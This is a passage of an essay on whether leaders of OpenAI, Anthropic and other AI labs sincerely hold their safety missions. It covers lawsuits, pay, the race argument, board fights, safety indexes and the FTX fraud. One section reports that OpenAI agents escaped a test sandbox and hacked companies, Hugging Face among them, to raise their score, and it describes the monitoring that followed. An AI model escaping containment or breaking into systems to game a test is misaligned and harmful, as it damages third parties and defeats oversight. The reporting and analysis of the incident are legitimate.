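Their consistency is some evidence of sincerity, but their early warnings were also partly self-interested. If Anyone Builds It suggests that talk of the end of the world helped executives raise tens of millions of dollars from funders who believed it more sincerely than they did. Altman was writing to Musk, who was very rich and already frightened of AI. When the founders were drafting OpenAI's public announcement, Musk told Altman that its whole point was "to attract top talent".

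Salaries offer evidence of belief that is harder to fake. In early 2016 OpenAI's founding staff earned $275,000 a year plus shares in Y Combinator, which figures from co-founder Greg Brockman imply were worth about $260,000. Brockman also listed rival offers. Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year, more than twice what he got at OpenAI even if the shares count as annual pay. But not everyone gave up money to join. DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000 in total, less than his OpenAI salary alone. OpenAI had also raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after its launch, because Altman expected DeepMind to try to hire them away. He told Musk that he thought they were all motivated by the mission, but that a raise would be a good signal.

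People can also half-believe something. If Anyone Builds It argues that many AI leaders accept in the abstract that AI could cause human extinction, but don't feel it. It quotes the remark that AI will probably end the world but "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei is still building AI, though his lower estimate of the risk is 10 percent, which is 10,000 times the bridge engineers' limit.

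Continuing to build AI doesn't prove that a developer is insincere about its dangers. Suppose he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent if only reckless companies are in the lead and 20 per cent if a careful one is among them. By his estimate, joining the race reduces the risk by a fifth. The argument works if those numbers are right, but a new competitor may also make every company move faster, and a developer who stands to become a billionaire has a strong incentive to believe the numbers.

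### What Musk's lawsuit revealed

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and the company of betraying its non-profit mission. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never ruled on whether anyone had betrayed the mission, but the case made public some unusually candid documents.

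The most revealing document is an email that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, sent in September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. They told Musk that although he said he didn't want to control AGI, he had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him. They asked Altman why he was so keen to be chief executive, and "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return within two or three years drive their own decisions. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

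People rarely admit to greed in a negotiation unless it is true, and the admission makes little sense unless those who made it thought money should not have been deciding the matter. Two people who had worked closely with Altman for nearly two years could not tell what he wanted, so outsiders should be cautious about guessing.

Brockman's private journal shows the same mixture. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and later wrote that it would be nice to be making the billions. In November 2017, he worried that if they promised to stay a non-profit and changed course three months later, the promise would have been a lie. He also wrote that turning the non-profit into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers quoted both passages against OpenAI. OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking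 and published more of the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Each side picked extracts to help its own case, but a complete cynic would have had no reason to write down these moral worries in a private journal.

The founders' court testimony is weaker evidence, because by then each had a case to win. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman testified his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. According to TechCentral.ie, he admitted that he had never given the $100,000 he pledged in 2015, but insisted that the mission had always been his "primary motivation". Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original purpose. He had given it about $38 million, a large sum but far less than the $1 billion he had first promised, and he was now running a competitor. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put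 AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it and have that control pass to his children.

The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with many current and former OpenAI employees. Hao reports that Sutskever told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. He said this at an internal meeting, so it is hard to explain as publicity. Hao also argues that the mission has been a very useful justification for gathering money, data and power, which can be true even if Sutskever was sincere.

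### Missionaries, mercenaries and everyone else

In mid-2025, Meta hired several senior researchers away from OpenAI with enormous pay packages. Sam Altman responded with a memo telling OpenAI staff that "Missionaries will beat mercenaries." The same memo promised a review of researchers' pay, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI hits the panic button*. TipRanks' *Meta's AI poaching efforts slammed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Wired reports* says he also told staff that OpenAI's stock had "much, much more upside" than Meta's. An employee who turned Meta down might therefore have stayed because they believed in the mission or because they expected to make more money from OpenAI's stock.

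The journalist Jasmine Sun has asked researchers at the leading companies, off the record, what they think about AI. In a June 2026 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said their motives were mixed. Some researchers were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, and others thought it was coming whatever they did. Some wanted to secure their own future in case automation left most people in a "permanent underclass". Almost all of them expected many jobs to disappear, and they had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old. People probably speak more freely off the record, but Sun talked to friends, acquaintances and strangers rather than a representative sample.

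The best-known survey of AI researchers is larger but provides less direct evidence. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Serious worry is clearly not limited to people with a company to promote. But the survey covered the whole field, and someone can think AI is dangerous without being devoted to any company's mission.

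Some staff express that worry under their own names. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A slowdown could make their shares less valuable, so signing went somewhat against their interests. But it was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and those who signed may differ from those who didn't.

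### Two other creeds

Some people in the industry believe just as strongly that caution is the danger. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that deaths which AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". This is Berlin's argument about a vast good, with delay treated as a crime. Anyone who accepts it has a moral reason to resist safety checks, whereas a believer in OpenAI's or Anthropic's stated mission has a reason to want them. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI, so his belief suits his interests at least as well as Altman's suits his, though that doesn't make it insincere.

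Others think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital minds, though that story comes mainly from Musk's side. Sun met a conference-goer who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after AGI. Sun's impression, shared with Qureshi, was that this belief is not common inside the companies. Even a few such people would matter, because someone with this view could sincerely want to build AGI without caring whether it benefits humanity.

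### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Cynics say executives warn about their own products either to advertise them, since a technology powerful enough to end the world is presumably worth investing in, or to frighten politicians into passing rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took this as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves or one another. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture".

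If the warnings are advertising, they have also hurt the companies. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei was turning the public against AI, at a time when opposition to data centres was growing. Amodei replied that the public's distrust had deeper causes, and that the fairest criticism of the companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October, AI leaders had become a serious political liability in Washington. The warnings may still impress investors and recruits, but a company that wanted only to sell AI could surely find a safer message.

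The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain level of revenue or training spending. This answers only part of the objection, because an exempt start-up would face the rules as soon as it became a serious rival, and a delay that applies equally to all the leaders lets each keep its place. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process.

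Altman's early emails are some evidence against the idea that he began supporting regulation only once he had a market to protect. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, he told Musk that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". But a month later he suggested delaying a public letter about regulation until the project was under way.

An executive's motives don't settle whether the rules he proposes are good. A sincere executive can propose a rule that happens to entrench his company, and the benefit may make it easier for him to believe in the rule. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI without leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, which is sensible whether or not Amodei means what he says.

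Sincerity wouldn't necessarily be reassuring either. The Algorithmic Bridge's 2023 *A Non-Cynical Reading of AI Risk Letters* argues that the people warning about extinction believe what they say, and that this is worse than greed because they want that risk to take priority over every other problem.

### Who counts as a believer

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind very likely believe that AGI is coming and will be momentous, and they probably think it is dangerous. They said so when such views seemed odd, and OpenAI's leaders said much the same in private. It is much less certain whether benefiting humanity matters more to them than money or control.

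A true believer also has to make personal sacrifices for the cause. The researchers who took large pay cuts to join OpenAI in 2015 and 2016 meet that test. Sutskever probably does too, since he gave up millions at Google. Brockman looks like a believer who also wanted to be rich. Altman is harder to classify. He held no equity in OpenAI in 2023, which is evidence against greed, but his colleagues' doubts were about power. Musk gave a lot of money and seems to have been afraid of AI, but he also wanted control. In 2025 he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", which sounds more like the curiosity Rotblat found at Los Alamos than commitment to a mission.

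Wealth has made belief harder to detect. In 2015 a careerist with Zaremba's choices would have gone to Facebook. Today a careerist and a believer would both take a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, so taking one is weak evidence of belief. The staff probably includes more careerists than it did, because the pay attracts them, though nobody seems to have measured this. Money has been one of the founders' motives since at least 2017, when Brockman's billion was still hypothetical.

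Giving the money away would be a clearer sign of belief in the mission. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. Someone with $5 billion who kept that pledge would still have $1 billion, but would have given up far more than most people ever do for a cause. Brockman's unpaid pledge of $100,000 shows why a pledge should count only once it is paid.

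## What AI developers have done when the mission met a constraint

Developers' pledges are weaker evidence of what they value than their actions when a board, a government or their own safety rules constrained them. Those who went ahead anyway have often argued that dangerous AI is coming regardless, so careful people should build it first.

### If we don't build it, someone worse will

OpenAI began with a version of this argument in 2015, when Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start a company they hoped would be more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that rushing would be reckless.

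In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how a careful company could make everyone's AI safer. It can publish safety techniques for others to copy and use responsible practices to attract staff. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

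This justifies joining the race only if rivals are likely to build dangerous AI soon even if the careful company stays out. The company must also remain more careful than its rivals while competing with them, and its presence must not make everyone hurry so much that the added haste does more harm than its care prevents.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent if the careful company stays out. If it joins, it has a 40 per cent chance of building the decisive system first, and that system would carry a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The overall risk then falls to 21 per cent (0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 25). The table shows what happens if competition lowers the company's standards.

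| Risk if the careful company builds it first | Overall risk | Extra risk from haste that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 21% | 4 points |
| 20% | 23% | 2 points |
| 24% | 24.6% | 0.4 points |

On the other hand, if rivals copy the company's methods and their own risk falls to 22 per cent, the overall risk in the first row drops to 19.2 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but on these figures a race to the top would help a good deal if it worked.

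Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He also grants that a company can set a good example from second place, though less powerfully. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's race to lead makes others race too. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the influence is not worth the extra speed.

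It would be evidence against the argument if rivals ignored the careful company's safety work or rushed out their own models whenever it released one, or if the company dropped its safeguards whenever they dropped theirs. But nothing is likely to settle the matter as clearly as Germany's surrender did for the atomic scientists, because each AI developer has several competitors. If one slows down, a company can still cite another as its reason to hurry. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders can't test that promise unless the company says in advance which findings would convince it.

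People can also use the argument to excuse each further step. A careful company needs a leading model to have much influence, and it needs paying customers to fund that model. If a rival is about to release something, waiting means losing the influence that justified taking part. In its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made pausing conditional on what competitors did. A conditional pledge can lapse when several companies approach the danger together, which is when a pause would matter most.

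One defence of voluntary pledges is that, even if companies didn't keep them all, they gave lawmakers tested practices to copy. This depends on lawmakers acting in time. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

The next step may be to let AI build better AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, concludes that this is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. A month later, Amodei wrote that it would be dangerous for any company to let AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. The two positions are compatible if people stay involved, but competition will create pressure to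 supervise less closely.

### Cal Newport and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked environment during a test of hacking skill. Axios reports that they reached the open internet and, to raise their score, broke into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei thought that a more capable group of agents behaving the same way could have caused a catastrophe.

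The computer scientist Cal Newport blames the developers' beliefs. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. He says OpenAI removed restrictions on the agents and contained them poorly because it was desperate to do well on a test it saw as a milestone towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares this to putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will last long enough to win a navigation contest.

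This resembles Berlin's worry about people who will sacrifice anything for a perfect future. But Newport has to infer the motive. He concedes that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may have added to the pressure, though he says that talking to people connected with the companies convinced him that futurist beliefs matter more. A company that cared only about money would also have wanted a high score, and one that sincerely feared AI would have wanted to know what its agents could do without restrictions, but none of these motives explains why the containment was weak.

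If belief in superintelligence were the main cause of such accidents, companies whose leaders don't hold that belief should have fewer of them. A reader of Newport's post objected that models from Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot had also escaped from test environments. Amodei says that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Nobody seems to have compared the rates at different companies.

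Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also installed monitoring tools that alert its safety teams to worrying activity and automatically pause the model if the teams can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes. A company blinded by its mission might have carried on, though almost any company would have reacted to such a public embarrassment.

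Newport also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to build superintelligence. The speed of progress in 2026 makes that harder to believe, but his charge of recklessness doesn't depend on it, because their carelessness is more dangerous if he is wrong about what they can build.

### How OpenAI got past its own limits

OpenAI's non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive if he put the mission at risk. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, then a director, had written a long memo accusing him of lying. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

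Conviction influenced both sides. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, reportedly told executives that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. Few cynics would say that, and here devotion to the mission was a reason to restrain the company. Many employees may have thought Altman was the best person to carry out the mission, and the board barely explained why it had dismissed him. But employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put that sale in doubt. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

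In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, although his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take the shares. The company dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

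Any company worried about its reputation might use such agreements, so they are weak evidence of zeal. But they do show that OpenAI used money to discourage criticism despite its mission to benefit humanity. Kokotajlo, who objected, was himself a true believer by any reasonable test, because he risked most of his wealth to stay free to speak.

OpenAI also loosened its legal limits on profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. In December 2024 it proposed to end the non-profit's control, but it backed down after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. An agreement reached in October 2025 removed the caps but left the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI's leaders said that AGI would cost far more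 than the founders had expected. They may well be right, but this is also the someone-worse argument applied to fundraising, since a company that can't raise enough money can't lead. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement again because it got in the way of a stock market listing.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the researchers had done.

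Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

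Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared, and both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a reasonable rule about confidential information and enforce it most strictly against people who cause trouble. Researchers who are convinced that lives are at stake may be more willing to bend such a rule, as Skitka's work on moral conviction and procedures would suggest. The three also feared that what OpenAI had said about their dismissal would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, that weakens the case for careful people joining the race, because careful employees do little good if they are afraid to object.

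### When developers held back

The AI employees' petition to the American government, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found another AI company.

Signing the letter took less courage than it may seem, because it committed nobody to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the letter asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI itself supported the letter in a statement that placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter is still what one would expect from people who sincerely believe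 they are racing only because others are. If everyone slowed down together, nobody would have to hurry to stop somebody worse from getting there first. But a cynic could also sign, since doing so required no sacrifice.

Anthropic gave up more in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic first wanted better security and alignment, which means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz, a close observer, had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic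 would not slow down on its own, so the delay went further than he expected.

The delay may have little effect on the danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, estimated that the six-week delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length. The setback is so short mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the estimate is probably slightly too low.

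Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model to help build the next one. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and that of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Still, the estimates suggest that the 14-day wait is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to accept a disadvantage than of a large gain in safety.

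Commercial pressure seems to have affected Anthropic's earlier decisions. The Next Web reports that Anthropic weakened its safety pledge to keep pace with competitors and withheld its most powerful model on safety grounds, then released a version of that model four days before filing to go public. The timing looks bad, but a company preparing to go public will be releasing products anyway, and the released version may have had better safeguards.

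Anthropic took a clearer risk in its dispute with the US Defense Department, with which it had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In February 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Amodei still refused to give way.

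Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work. In effect, the court accepted that a supplier's convictions could make it a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

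The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, equal to about 1.2 per cent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026. The bigger threat was losing defence contractors as customers and having the government as an enemy.

Anthropic could easily have justified giving in with the someone-worse argument, that a less careful company would supply the military instead. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, while nearly 1,000 of their own employees urged them to resist. Anthropic's refusal is probably the best evidence that its leaders will sometimes keep to a limit even when doing so hurts the company. The limit was narrow, though. Anthropic once banned military uses and now seeks defence work, and the Future of Life Institute's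 reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements".

### Who could overrule a sincere founder

A founder who believes that his company must lead for humanity's sake may be hard to talk out of a mistake, so it matters whether anyone can stop him. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust for a related purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trust's members would over time gain the power to elect most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *S-1* describes the trustees as independent and financially disinterested.

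The founders have kept a lot of power too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the seven co-founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. The share carries no right to profits. It lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes split the same way as the public shareholders' votes.

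This arrangement separates money from control. A co-founder could give away 98 per cent of his shares and still have a say in that vote, so the founders' pledge to donate 80 per cent of their wealth is evidence against greed but doesn't reduce their power. The arrangement protects the mission from investors who want quick profits, but it doesn't protect anyone from founders who are sincerely wrong.

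The directors elected by the trust could formally outvote Amodei on the board, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, the employees sided with the founder against the board. Anthropic's employees chose a company with a mission, so many probably share its founders' beliefs, and many also own shares. They may be the people least likely to vote against Amodei in a crisis. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned before the filing that a trust can lack practical power even if nobody meant to sabotage it.

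An Anthropic trustee with no shares in the company has no reason to chase profit, but may still accept the argument that Anthropic must stay ahead of someone worse. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a physicist. Mowshowitz complains that this looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That could help the trustees restrain a true believer, since outsiders are less likely to share the founders' assumptions. But outsiders also depend more on the founders and staff to explain the risks. Anthropic has begun to give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and they could provide the trustees with another source of information.

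Founders with less interest in safety have similar control. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. So a founder's wish to keep control is not a sign of zeal. The checks at other AI developers are not obviously stronger either. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

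### Do companies with a weaker safety mission behave worse?

The Future of Life Institute's ratings from July 2026 suggest that companies that talk less about safety are less careful, the opposite of what one might expect if devotion to the mission made developers reckless. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta came fourth. Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed, and Mistral, whose leaders often play down the dangers of advanced AI, came last.

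Musk's company, xAI, is evidence that fear of AI doesn't necessarily make a developer careful. Musk warned about the danger earlier and more loudly than most, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

The ratings are weak evidence about which companies are dangerous. Many of the indicators concern published plans, transparency and governance, which a company with a safety mission is likely to work on, so a high rating partly reflects the mission itself. Rich companies can also afford more people to write safety frameworks and run tests. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, and the panel includes the founders of two advocacy groups. Their views seem to have made them harsh towards every company, though, as none got better than a C− for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

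The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June, so its scores don't reflect the Hugging Face attack, which came from the second-placed company. The sample of nine companies is also very small, and the companies differ in size, country and law as well as in their founders' beliefs.

The comparison's largest omission is what each company's models can do. A careless company with a weak model may endanger fewer people than a fairly careful company with the strongest one. The index also grades each company separately, so a company can rank first while making all the others develop AI faster.

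## Fraud and violence in movements concerned with AI

Many of the first people to worry about advanced AI, including several of Anthropic's founders and early funders, had ties to two overlapping movements. Effective altruists try to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, and many are longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Rationalists, who gathered around LessWrong from 2009, try to reason better and have discussed dangerous AI from the start. Both movements encourage people to act on arguments that most of the public finds strange, and both have had members who did serious harm or are accused of it.

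### Sam Bankman-Fried and the money at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, suggested that he could do a lot of good by earning a large salary and giving it away. He became a trader and gave away about half his pay. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. By 2022 he was a multibillionaire, and his foundation was funding work on the dangers of AI.

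FTX's customers thought the exchange was keeping their deposits safe, but Bankman-Fried was secretly moving the money to Alameda, which spent it on investments, property, loans to executives and political donations. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw and FTX could not pay them. The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

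A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. On 12 June 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction, writing that he had used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank". He had applied for a presidential pardon that week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court for a new trial, as Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026) reports.

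Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rested partly on the claim that his investments were sound and would eventually have repaid everyone in full. One of them was a $500 million stake in Anthropic, which the administrators of his bankrupt company later sold for about $1.3 billion. The judges replied that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). The courts therefore did not have to decide whether he was a believer or a cynic.

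### A believer who bet too much, or a cynic with a cover story?

Bankman-Fried had explained his attitude to risk on Twitter in 2020, using the example of a bet with a 10 per cent chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for making a gambler's money grow as fast as possible over many bets, the best stake is about a tenth of what the gambler has. Bankman-Fried said he would stake more like half. A second billion dollars does little for a rich person's comfort, but he thought it could do nearly as much good as the first if he gave it away, so he saw little reason to be cautious.

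In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, and to keep playing double or nothing. When Cowen objected that he would almost certainly end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

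| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million | 1.49 |

The average keeps rising while survival becomes almost impossible, so someone who cares only about the average should never stop.

Bankman-Fried's taste for risk doesn't explain theft, since he could have gambled with his own money. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, offered an explanation. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in that outlook, because only producing the most good mattered. Ellison had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame him. But her account fits what he had told Cowen, and he had given away half his salary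 years before he had a reputation to protect.

The best evidence for the cynical reading is Bankman-Fried's exchange of messages with the journalist Kelsey Piper, which *Vox* published days after FTX collapsed. Piper asked whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that this was a lot of it but not all. He described a "dumb game we woke westerners play", in which people say the right things so that everyone will like them. Ellison testified that he thought driving a Toyota Corolla was better for his image than driving a luxury car.

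Bankman-Fried later said he had thought he was talking to a friend, and had been referring to companies' superficial displays of virtue, not his own giving. If he did think the exchange was private, the messages are better evidence of his views. But they don't show that he cared only about money. One of the statements he disowned in them was his claim to Piper earlier that year that it was a mistake to do wrong for the greater good. Someone who sincerely wanted to do the most good, but thought the rule of honesty applied only to other people, could have written the same messages.

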